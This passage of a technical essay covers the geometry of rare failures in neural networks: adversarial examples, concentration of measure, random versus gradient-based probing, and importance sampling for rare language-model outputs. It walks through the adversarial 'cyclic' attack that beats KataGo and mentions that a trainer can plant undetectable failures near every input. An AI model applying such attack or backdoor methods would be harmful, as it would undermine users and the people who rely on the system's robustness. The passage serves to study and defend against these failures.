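None of this gives a minimum size for the balls. Even a wide ball can have almost no volume in a space of many dimensions. For example, pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a standard set of handwritten digits, form a 784-dimensional space. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1, the whole space of pictures has volume 1, but a ball of radius 1 has volume below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. A failure region can therefore be "not negligible" in both senses and still be far too improbable for random testing to find.

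### Untame labels and data on a surface

The correct labelling need not be tame. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" exactly on the fat Cantor set S, which is nowhere dense but has measure ½. A network that always answers "no" is as simple as possible, but its failure set is S, so measure and category again differ on whether that set is negligible.

Tasks of this kind occur in physics. *Riddled Basins* (Alexander, Yorke and colleagues, 1992) describes systems in which the starting points that lead to one long-term outcome have positive area, but every disc around such a point also contains a positive area of starting points that lead elsewhere. A network that predicts the same outcome throughout a small disc around such a point will be wrong on part of the disc, however well it is trained.

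The labels are more plausibly tame for everyday pictures. If a person can distinguish only finitely many levels of brightness at finitely many places, and always gives the same label when those levels are the same, then the pictures with a given label form a finite union of boxes.

A second assumption is that the data distribution gives zero probability to sets of zero volume. The theorem is only about volume, and a distribution can put all its probability on a surface of zero volume. Suppose the inputs are points (x, y) in the plane, but y is always 0 in the data. If the correct answer is always "yes" and a classifier answers "yes" only when y ≠ 0, its failure set is the line y = 0. This set is tame, has zero area and is nowhere dense in the plane, but the error rate is 1. Two ReLU neurons can compute the classifier's rule, because ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) is positive exactly when y ≠ 0.

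One can fix this by applying the theorem within the surface. If the surface is tame and the distribution has a density on it, the failures on the surface either contain a patch of it or are negligible in both senses relative to it. In the example, they contain the whole line. A proof that failures have zero volume in pixel space is therefore evidence of a low error rate only if the distribution has a density in pixel space.

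### Stored pictures and token strings

Computers store pictures with finite precision, so with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels there are only 256⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. These pictures are isolated from one another, like the whole numbers, so the only meagre set of them is the empty set.

Measure behaves the same way if the distribution has full support, meaning that every picture has positive probability. Only the empty set is then null, so the two notions agree, and proving that failures are negligible in either sense means proving that there are none. If some pictures have probability zero, any nonempty set of those pictures is null but not meagre.

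The inputs to a language model are finite strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. There are only countably many such strings, even if their length has no limit. They have no natural notion of "arbitrarily close", so each string counts as isolated and only the empty set is meagre. Only the empty set is null under a distribution with full support, meaning one that gives every string positive probability. Full support is a natural assumption because language models normally turn their scores into probabilities with an exponential formula that never gives exactly zero, so any token can follow any text unless someone cuts off the unlikely ones.

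Suppose a model fails on exactly one string of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A uniformly random 50-token string matches it with probability about 10⁻²³⁵. Neither measure nor category counts this failure as negligible, although in practice random testing would never find it. For discrete inputs, the useful questions are how probable a failure is and how easily someone can search for it. Infinite data streams, however, form an uncountable complete space in which the two notions can disagree.

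### Zero sets in the space of weights

A network's weights are usually idealised as real numbers, even if its inputs are tokens, so one can ask which weight settings produce a given failure. When an equation defines the failure, measure and category often agree on whether the set of those settings is negligible, even without assuming tameness.

A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals a convergent power series. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) lists sigmoid, tanh, arctan and softplus among the analytic activation functions. ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. Sine is analytic, although it is not tame on the whole line.

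The zero set of a real-analytic function D on n-dimensional space is null and nowhere dense, unless D is zero everywhere. In one dimension, D(x) near a zero a equals (x − a)^k times a factor that is not zero at a. The zeros are therefore isolated, so there are only countably many of them.

In the plane, D is not always zero on some horizontal line, so it has at most countably many zeros there. Any vertical line on which D is always zero crosses the horizontal line at one of those zeros, so there are at most countably many such vertical lines, and their total area is zero. Every other vertical line contains only countably many zeros, so the whole zero set has area zero and contains no disc. The zero set is also closed, because D is continuous, so it is nowhere dense. The same steps work in higher dimensions.

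Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, apply this fact to transformers. The failure they consider is a collision, in which two different prompts produce exactly the same internal vector at the last token. For a fixed pair of prompts, let D be the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. D is analytic if the activation functions are, and they show that D is nonzero for some weight setting. The set of weight settings that make this pair collide is therefore null and nowhere dense. Since there are countably many pairs of prompts, the set of weight settings that produce at least one collision is null and meagre.

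If the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, the untrained model has no collisions with probability one. The paper also proves that this remains true after finitely many steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, because those steps cannot move the weights into a null set with positive probability. The researchers found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models.

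The analytic assumption is needed because, without it, two inputs can produce the same output on a set of weights with positive measure. Suppose a single neuron with weight w and no bias receives the inputs 1 and 2. With ReLU, which is not analytic, both outputs are zero for every w ≤ 0, so the inputs collide on half of the weight line. With softplus, which is analytic, the outputs ln(1 + e^w) and ln(1 + e^(2w)) are equal only when w = 0.

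The argument covers exact coincidences, which must satisfy an equation, but a wrong label usually depends on an inequality, such as the "ostrich" score exceeding the "car" score. If a model strictly satisfies this inequality on a picture of a car, so does every model with slightly different weights. The bad weight settings therefore contain a ball and are not negligible in either measure or category. Computers also round numbers, so two vectors that differ by less than the rounding error become equal in practice.

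### Measurements around real images

The theorems allow failure regions of any thickness, so experiments have to show how thick they are. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, created adversarial images for shallow and deep classifiers, using handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs. They added random noise of different strengths to see whether the classifier's answer stayed wrong. They found that adversarial images fill large regions of pixel space and are not isolated points, which is further evidence against the analogy with the rationals.

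In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) looked for many mutually perpendicular changes that each make the same image adversarial. They report that adversarial examples span a contiguous space of about 25 dimensions, and that different models share part of this space. The figure counts perpendicular changes, not the dimensions of the failure region, which has as many dimensions as the input space if it contains a ball.

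Suppose the boundary of the failure region is flat and lies at distance d from an image. A change of length L crosses the boundary if its component directly toward the boundary is at least d. By Pythagoras's theorem, at most (L/d)² mutually perpendicular changes of length L can do this. If the changes are five times as long as the shortest one that crosses, up to 25 perpendicular directions are possible, so a single flat boundary close to the image could account for a count of this size.

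Tanay and Griffin had proposed such a boundary a year earlier, as an alternative to the idea that pockets of failure are scattered densely through image space. They argue that real images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space. A classifier's boundary has to cross this surface in the right place, but training data hardly constrain the boundary away from the surface, so it can tilt until it runs close to the data.

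Their example with a normal distribution shows that tilting a boundary can have little effect on accuracy. The data have variance 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another. Tilting a linear boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the direction of low variance changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical data point. If the original boundary was correct, the failure region consists of the two wedges between the old and new boundaries, which take up 40% of the directions in the plane and contain 0.2% of the data. The region is thick, simple in shape and almost empty of data. With no variance at all in the second direction, tilting by any angle short of 90 degrees changes no labels.

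Boundary tilting also fits the noise experiments. In a high-dimensional space, a random change to a normal image rarely points towards the boundary, so it seldom causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed. Once a targeted change has moved an image well across the boundary, a random change is just as unlikely to bring it back.

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on linear classifiers. A classifier trained with little regularisation (a weak penalty on complicated solutions) overfitted the data by tilting its boundary and had strong adversarial examples. Proper regularisation prevented the strongest ones. They also built a task without any adversarial examples, using images with random noise on the left half and plain black or white on the right. The trained classifier ignored the left half, so its answer could be changed only by changing the shade of the right half, which also changed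 the true class.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) develop a similar picture for deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They propose that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the surface of natural images, then bends it into shallow dimples so that each training image is on the correct side. To test this, they estimated the image surface and found that adversarial changes had to be much larger when restricted to it, which supports the view that the nearest failures lie just off the surface.

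All these experiments start from real or training-like images and search nearby, so they reveal little about failure regions elsewhere in pixel space. They also measure distance and thickness, neither of which determines how often users will meet a failure. In the tilting example, if the variance were a hundred times smaller, the wedges would still cover 40% of directions but would contain only about a tenth as much of the data.

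## Failure regions that are improbable yet close to most inputs

A tame failure set cannot be both null and dense, but it can be extremely improbable and lie near most inputs. We describe this situation with the error rate μ(E) and the probability μ(E^r) that a random input lies within distance r of a failure. For a real network, we fix r, usually at a change too small for a person to notice, and ask how small μ(E) can be while μ(E^r) is close to 1.

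For the open dense set G₂₀, μ(E^r) is 1 for every r > 0, but for a tame failure set and a distribution with a density, it falls to the error rate as r goes to zero. The useful information is therefore the distance r at which μ(E^r) becomes large.

That distance depends on how one measures changes. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the maximum norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, three per pixel. Changing every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the picture 0.01 in the maximum norm but 0.55 in Euclidean distance.

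### A grid of failing cubes

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random in the 100-dimensional unit cube, and measure distance by the maximum norm. Divide the cube into a grid of cells of width h. At the centre of each cell, put a smaller cube of half-width h/4 in which the model always fails.

Each failing cube is half as wide as its cell in all 100 directions, so failures fill 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion random inputs per second, finding the first failure would take about 40 trillion years on average. Yet every input is within h/4 of a failing cube in each coordinate, because each cell extends h/2 from its centre and the failing cube extends h/4.

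An input fails only if all 100 of its coordinates lie in the middle half of their range within the cell. For a typical input, about 50 of them do. An attacker who knows the layout can produce a failure by moving each of the others by at most h/4. Random noise produces a failure only if it leaves all 100 coordinates in the middle half at once. Adding independent noise to a uniformly random input gives another uniformly random input, apart from effects at the edges of the cube, so the noisy input is about as unlikely to fail as a fresh one.

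The rarity of failures and their distance from inputs vary independently here. Halving h halves the distance to the nearest failure but leaves the error rate at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while adding dimensions lowers the error rate without changing the distance. The Euclidean distance is larger than the change in any single coordinate, about h for a typical input and 2.5h at the corner of a cell, because many coordinates have to change at once.

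A ReLU network with 900 neurons can have exactly this failure set. Four layers with two neurons per coordinate turn each coordinate into a sawtooth with eight teeth, which is at least ½ exactly when the coordinate is in the middle half of its tooth. One more layer computes ReLU(½ − t) for each of the 100 sawtooth values t, and the sum of these outputs is zero exactly on the failing cubes. If the correct answer is always "no" and the network outputs "yes" when the sum is zero, then it has failures within 1/32 of every input. As with the sawtooth network, this doesn't show that training would find such a network, only that one exists.

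### Why even one compact failure region can be close to most inputs

The failures in the grid are close to every input because we spread them out evenly. When inputs have many dimensions, failures can be close to most inputs even if they all lie in a single region.

Suppose that an input consists of n independent numbers, each from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(t) be the probability that such a number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that every measurable failure set E satisfies

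μ(E^r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r),

where r is a Euclidean distance. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are therefore the best case: among failure sets with a given error rate, they are the ones that stay away from the most inputs.

A model that fails exactly on the half-space where the first coordinate exceeds 3.09 has an error rate of Φ(−3.09), or about 0.001. The 90% of inputs whose first coordinate is above −1.28 all lie within 4.37 of this half-space. By the inequality, any other failure set of probability 0.001 also lies within about 4.37 of at least 90% of inputs.

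The distance 4.37 does not depend on n, whereas the typical length of an input is about √n. With 3,072 coordinates that length is about 55, so changing an input by 8% of its length is enough to reach the failure region. A typical input is long because it has many coordinates, but it extends only about one unit in any given direction, and an attacker needs to move it in only one direction.

This distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. At an error rate of one in a billion, at least 90% of inputs lie within 7.28 of a failure. At 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the error rate of the grid example, at least 90% still lie within 12.8.

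This behaviour is called concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated, for a given way of measuring distance, if almost all of its probability lies within a short distance of any set of moderate probability. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar inequality for uniformly random points in the unit cube. For Euclidean distance, the right-hand side has about 2.51r instead of r. A failure set that fills 0.001 of the cube is therefore within 1.75 of at least 90% of uniformly random pictures. For pictures with 3,072 brightness values, a distance of 1.75 is a typical change of about 8 steps per value on the usual scale of 255.

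The same inequality holds for the maximum norm but is much less useful there. Suppose a classifier fails exactly when the first brightness value is below 0.001. In the maximum norm, a change of 8/255 reaches a failure from only about 3% of uniformly random pictures, because changing the other values doesn't help the attacker. Concentration in the cube therefore does not guarantee that most pictures are within a small maximum-norm distance of a failure. In the grid example, most pictures are that close only because of how we arranged the failures.

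### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on a task with a known distribution and known correct labels. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

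They then looked for failures by gradient search, which repeatedly moves an input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error score. After each step they put the point back on its own sphere, so it kept its correct label and remained a possible input. The search found failures at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

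For this task, Gilmer and colleagues prove a bound that applies to every classifier. If μ(E) is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, the average distance to the nearest failure on that sphere is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error can be at most 0.10. It is largest when the errors form a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. To double this maximum, a classifier would have to reduce its error rate to below two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks with three architectures and different amounts of data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest possible.

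The network with no observed errors also fits the bound. Its 10 million correct answers on the inner sphere are consistent with an error rate of at most about three in ten million, and at that rate the bound allows an average distance of up to 0.22. The failures were therefore somewhat closer than the bound requires.

A simpler network shows how a model can be almost always right for the wrong reasons. It has one hidden layer and squares its totals instead of applying ReLU. After a suitable rotation of the input, its decision depends on whether

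α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

is above or below 1. The network is perfect if and only if every coefficient αᵢ is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has its length spread over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. A point that lies mostly along one bad axis fails, but such points are extraordinarily rare. Gilmer and colleagues estimate error rates of 10⁻¹¹ or less for networks of this kind.

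With unlimited training data, the same architecture learned coefficients that were all in the correct range, and it had no failures. So failures are not inevitable on this task. The theorem's conclusion that failures are close to most inputs holds only if the error rate is above zero.

### Are nearby failures inevitable?

Shafahi and colleagues prove a result that does not assume any errors. Consider a class of pictures whose probability density in the unit cube is never above U, and a classifier that assigns this class to at most half of the cube. For a random picture from the class, the probability that it is misclassified or lies within Euclidean distance r of a point with a different label is at least

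1 − U·e^(−2πr²)/(2πr).

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality to the region where the classifier gives any other label. That region fills at least half of the cube, so its r-neighbourhood covers almost all of the cube. The bound U limits how much of the class's probability can lie in the small volume that remains. If a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and the result applies to more than 99.9% of the class at r = 1.

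As with the looser definitions of an adversarial example, a nearby point with a different label need not be a failure. For instance, if the true classes are the two halves of the cube, every input is within ½ of the boundary between them, but a perfect classifier has no failures. The theorem implies failures only if small changes to an input don't change its correct label.

Small changes to a photograph usually leave its label the same, but photographs occupy very little of the cube, which makes U enormous. If a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube of side ½ in 3,072 dimensions, U would be 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until r was above about 18, far more than a subtle change.

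Shafahi and colleagues therefore argue that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions. They enlarged MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean length of every image. They prove that it also doubles the change needed to fool every possible classifier, so higher resolution alone does not make the task more vulnerable.

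Shafahi and colleagues then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072), but classifiers of the photographs were much easier to fool, even after training on adversarial examples. Photographs vary in more ways than digits do, so their classes are probably less tightly packed and have a smaller U. But nobody knows the value of U for either data set, and they conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed".

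### How concentrated real pictures are

If concentration explained the vulnerability of real classifiers, any failure set with the same error rate would have to be close to about as many pictures as theirs. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by searching for counterexamples. For a given error rate α and distance r, they looked for a set E with μ(E) at least α and μ(E^r) as small as possible.

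For the maximum norm, they found dense clusters of training pictures, covered them with boxes, and took everything outside the boxes as the failure set. For Euclidean distance, they built the set from balls, adding one at a time so that the set's neighbourhood took in as few extra pictures as possible. They measured both probabilities on test pictures not used to place the boxes or balls. They also prove that, in principle, searches of this type converge to the true minimum as the number of boxes or balls grows together with the amount of data.

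The table compares their constructed sets with classifiers that other researchers trained to resist attacks. For the classifiers, the last column gives the success rate of known attacks. The true probability that an input is near a failure may be higher, since an attack can miss a nearby failure.

| Pictures and distance r | Failure set | μ(E) | μ(E^r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum norm, 0.3 | constructed | 1.35% | 8.28% |
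| | trained classifier | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean, 1.5 | constructed | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| | trained classifier | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | constructed | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| | trained classifier | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The classifier was close to the best that Mahloujifar and colleagues could construct for digits and the maximum norm, but far worse in the other two comparisons. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points. A better search might lower that figure by finding a set with an even smaller neighbourhood.

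CIFAR-10 is also much less concentrated than uniformly random pictures. One constructed set had a probability of 5.14%, and its neighbourhood within a Euclidean distance of 0.49 had a probability of 5.83%. For uniformly random pictures, the inequality for the cube implies that the second probability would be at least 34%.

Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only cause of adversarial examples. However, they note that learning a classifier with the smaller neighbourhood may be infeasible. Their sets show where failures could be, but no known training method puts them there. The trained classifiers in the comparison date from 2018 and 2019, so the size of the gap applies to the methods of that time.

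Limits on training could explain part of the gap. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) construct classification tasks in which a ReLU network of any fixed size, given enough data, is either inaccurate or has failures extremely close to some of its training or test points. They also prove that some network classifies every point in the same data correctly, along with a small region around each, but its size has to depend on the data. The tasks can have as few as two dimensions, so concentration is not the cause. However, they choose the tasks and distributions to produce the effect, and the theorem guarantees nearby failures for a certain number of data points, not for most inputs.

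### Random probing and adversarial search

Engineers often test robustness by adding random noise to an input and checking whether the answer changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how rarely this works. Suppose that a flat decision boundary passes at distance d from an input in n dimensions, and draw a random point from the ball of radius R around the input, where R is at least d. The probability that the point is on the other side of the boundary is at most

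½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

A short geometric argument gives this bound. The boundary cuts off a cap of the ball whose flat base is a disc of radius √(R² − d²). The cap fits inside a half-ball with the same base. The half-ball has ½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2) times the volume of the full ball, because volume grows with the n-th power of the radius.

With R = 2d, the bound is 37.5% in two dimensions and below 10⁻¹⁹² in 3,072 dimensions. A random change of length R typically moves an input only about R/√n towards the boundary, which is R/55 when n = 3,072. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach the boundary with a change of length d.

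To see whether real networks behave this way, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each correctly classified picture, they calculated a single gradient, the direction in which the network's error score rises fastest, then tried 256 step lengths along it and recorded the shortest that changed the answer. They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each picture for which this attack had worked, at several multiples of the attack's length.

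The results below are medians over nine pairs of classes. The attack worked on about 90% of correctly classified test pictures. The last column gives the share of these attackable pictures that at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations flipped. The middle column applies the theorem to 2,000 attempts, assuming the attack's length is the true distance to the boundary.

| Maximum noise length, relative to the attack | Predicted chance of a flip in 2,000 attempts | Measured share of pictures flipped |
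|---|---|---|
| 2 times | below 10⁻¹⁸⁸ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | below 10⁻²⁴ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | at most 0.02% | 40.57% |

In the measurements, as in the theorem, random probing is far less effective than search. A search using one gradient and at most 256 trials found a failure for nine pictures in ten, while 2,000 random changes of up to twice the length found one for about three pictures in a test set of 2,000. But the measured rates are vastly higher than the theorem predicts.

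Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the attack. It searches along one straight line, so the length of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. For a few images, this length certainly overestimated the distance, because random noise of the same length or shorter also changed the model's answer. The attack tried step lengths about 0.02 apart, which matters for images almost on the boundary.

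One picture of a cat shows how large the effect could be. The attack needed a change of length 1.94 to flip the model's answer, and 83 of 2,000 random changes ten times as long also flipped it. If the boundary were flat, that rate would mean it was only about 0.6 from the picture, less than a third of the length the attack needed. But the boundary may be curved, or there may be several boundaries in different directions, and either could make random flips more common than the theorem predicts.

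The same pattern appears in larger networks. Sutton and colleagues tested two standard classifiers on ImageNet photographs, each with 150,528 brightness values. The attack worked on 94% and 97% of the pictures. Random noise ten times as long as the attack's change altered the classification of only 2.5% and 1.4% of the pictures where the attack had worked, compared with about 41% for CIFAR-10. This is consistent with noise becoming less effective in higher dimensions.

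Training with random noise did not help either. When Sutton and colleagues added noise of up to 0.5 to every brightness value, the median test accuracy across the nine pairs fell from 95.8% to 88.8%, and the median share of attackable pictures rose from 90% to 98%.

Noise finds failures when typical inputs are close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues consider two half-balls of radius 1 that touch along their flat faces, each containing one class. When the dimension n is large, most points of a half-ball are within a few multiples of 1/√n of its flat face. Noise of length 1 also moves a point by about 1/√n towards or away from the face, so it moves about a quarter of all inputs across the boundary, however large n is. If a fixed gap separates the half-balls, this proportion falls exponentially as n grows. Random tests therefore miss the nearby failures because of the margin around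 typical inputs, which normally counts as a sign of robustness.

Gradient search has limits too, since it depends on the gradient pointing towards a failure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant failures close to every input, and nobody without a secret key can feasibly detect them by querying the model.

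## Why rare failures survive training, and how their probability is estimated

Rare failures are often durable (they survive further training or repair) simply because the training data contain no examples of them.

### Regions that the training data miss

Suppose that a region of the input space has probability p and that a model learns from n independent random examples. Each example misses the region with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

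(1 − p)^n,

or about e^(−np) when p is small. A million examples miss a region of probability one in ten million about 90% of the time. A test set of another million examples then also misses it about 90% of the time, so the region usually goes unnoticed until users reach it.

To see how much error such regions cause, suppose that the model is right in every region from which it has seen an example and wrong in every other. A region then adds p to the error rate if the data miss it, and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is

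p(1 − p)^n.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that a region's expected contribution to the error is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is just below 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. Much more probable regions almost always appear in the data, and much less probable ones add little error even when they are missing from it. With a million examples, the expected contribution of any single region is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁷.

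These contributions add up, so k separate regions can contribute up to k/(en) to the expected error rate. If 100,000 regions each have probability one in a million, a million training examples miss about 36,800 of them, and the expected error rate is 3.68%. A test of 10,000 inputs would then find about 370 errors, nearly all in different regions. If engineers fixed every known failure by adding examples from those regions and retraining the model, 99% of the failing regions would remain, and the error rate would fall only to about 3.64%.

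A second million random examples would help more, reducing the expected error rate to 1.35%. But real inputs may include regions of many different probabilities. Suppose the i-th region has probability 0.61/i², so the probabilities add up to one. The expected error rate after n random examples is then about 0.69/√n, and a hundred times as much data reduces it only tenfold. As the data cover the more probable regions, most of the remaining error comes from less probable ones.

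With unlimited data, random examples eventually land in any region of positive probability, with probability one. The same holds for countably many such regions at once, because a countable union of null sets is null, although some regions remain unseen after any finite number of examples. If the failure set is null, random examples never land in it, but the failures also never occur as long as inputs come from the same distribution.

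Models often generalise correctly to regions absent from their training data, so the assumption behind these sums is too pessimistic. It is also too optimistic, because models can fail even in regions with many training examples.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. It learns by self-play, so most of its training data are positions from games against itself. It chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of search steps per move is called visits.

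*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first one led KataGo to end the game too early, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

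The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the researchers trained another. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% against the original. Even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the original program lost 36 of 50 games.

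The attackers play Go badly, and human amateurs beat them. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so this estimate gave no warning. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. Without retraining, the cyclic attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

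In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same strategy.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on cyclic positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. They then trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional network was the cause of the weakness.

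The table gives the attackers' win rates. The "old" attack is the one the defence was meant to stop, and the "new" attack is the one researchers trained afterwards.

| Defence | Old attack, before | Old attack, after | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early passing | 99.9% (no search) | 0% | 95.7% (4,096 visits) |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2023 | 97% (4,096 visits) | 0% (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
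| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | 97% (4,096 visits) | 0% | 75% (4,096 visits), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine-round arms race | 97% (4,096 visits) | a few per cent | 59% (4,096 visits), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 97% (4,096 visits) | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Most attackers still used less computing power than the programs they attacked. The attacker that beat the May 2024 program used 9% as much as that program, and the final arms-race attacker used 26%. The vision transformer was the exception, because its training was short.

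Nearly all the successful attacks were cyclic, differing in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that humans find these differences subtle and can easily defend against all the variants, but that the networks do not seem to generalise smoothly from one to another. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version.

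The variants behave like the separate regions in the calculation above, in that training removes the ones it includes and leaves others. The general weakness persists even though each fixed attack was easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. They suspect that self-play is a cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. They also mention a hybrid of the two network types that another group developed in 2024. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

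### Why plain sampling fails

The obvious way to estimate the probability p of a failure is to draw N random inputs and count the failures. The expected count is Np, and the typical relative error is about 1/√(Np). Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples, which is 100 billion for a failure of probability 10⁻⁹. With far fewer than 1/p samples, the count is nearly always zero, and we can't tell from it whether p is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. If N tests find no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/N.

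In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built a benchmark for comparing estimation methods. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random text, including English words, Spanish tokens and hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. A "failure" was an input for which the model gave its highest score to a particular next token. They ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and found target tokens whose probability of receiving the highest score was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, too few for plain sampling to find even one failure for most of these tokens.

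### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. If μ(x) is the original probability of input x, each failing input counts as μ(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The average of these weights over samples from q has expected value μ(E), the true failure probability.

For example, suppose a model fails only when 20 fair coin tosses all come up heads, which has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. If we instead toss coins that land heads 90% of the time, about 12% of the samples fail, and we weight each failure by (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand samples then give an estimate with a typical error of 8 or 9%. Plain sampling would need about 145 million samples for the same accuracy.

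For a language model, the difficulty is choosing q. Wu and Hilton tried two ways. The first, ITGIS, keeps the tokens independent but makes helpful tokens more common. At position i, it gives token v a probability proportional to

μᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where sᵢ(v) estimates how much token v raises the target's score, and the constant T controls how strongly this matters. The method finds sᵢ and q together:

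1. Start with all sᵢ equal to zero, so that q is the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from q and record the average weight, counting inputs that miss the target as zero.
3. Use gradients of the target's score on these inputs to update sᵢ and therefore q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 256 batches, then average the recorded values.

ITGIS can miss failures that depend on combinations of tokens, such as two tokens being equal. The second method, MHIS, accounts for combinations by making q(x) proportional to μ(x) · exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's score on the whole input. It samples from q by a random walk that changes one token at a time. The walk uses gradients to propose each change, then accepts or rejects the change so that, in the long run, inputs appear in proportion to q(x).

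Both methods rely on finding failures. If the search misses a failing region, the estimate is too low, and if it finds no failures, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. No known search can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if we treat the function's outputs as random.

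Engineers can also repair a model by training it to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding failures and training on them, much as KataGo's developers did. A method that estimates the probability without finding failures could therefore lead to a new kind of repair.

### Recombining internal activations

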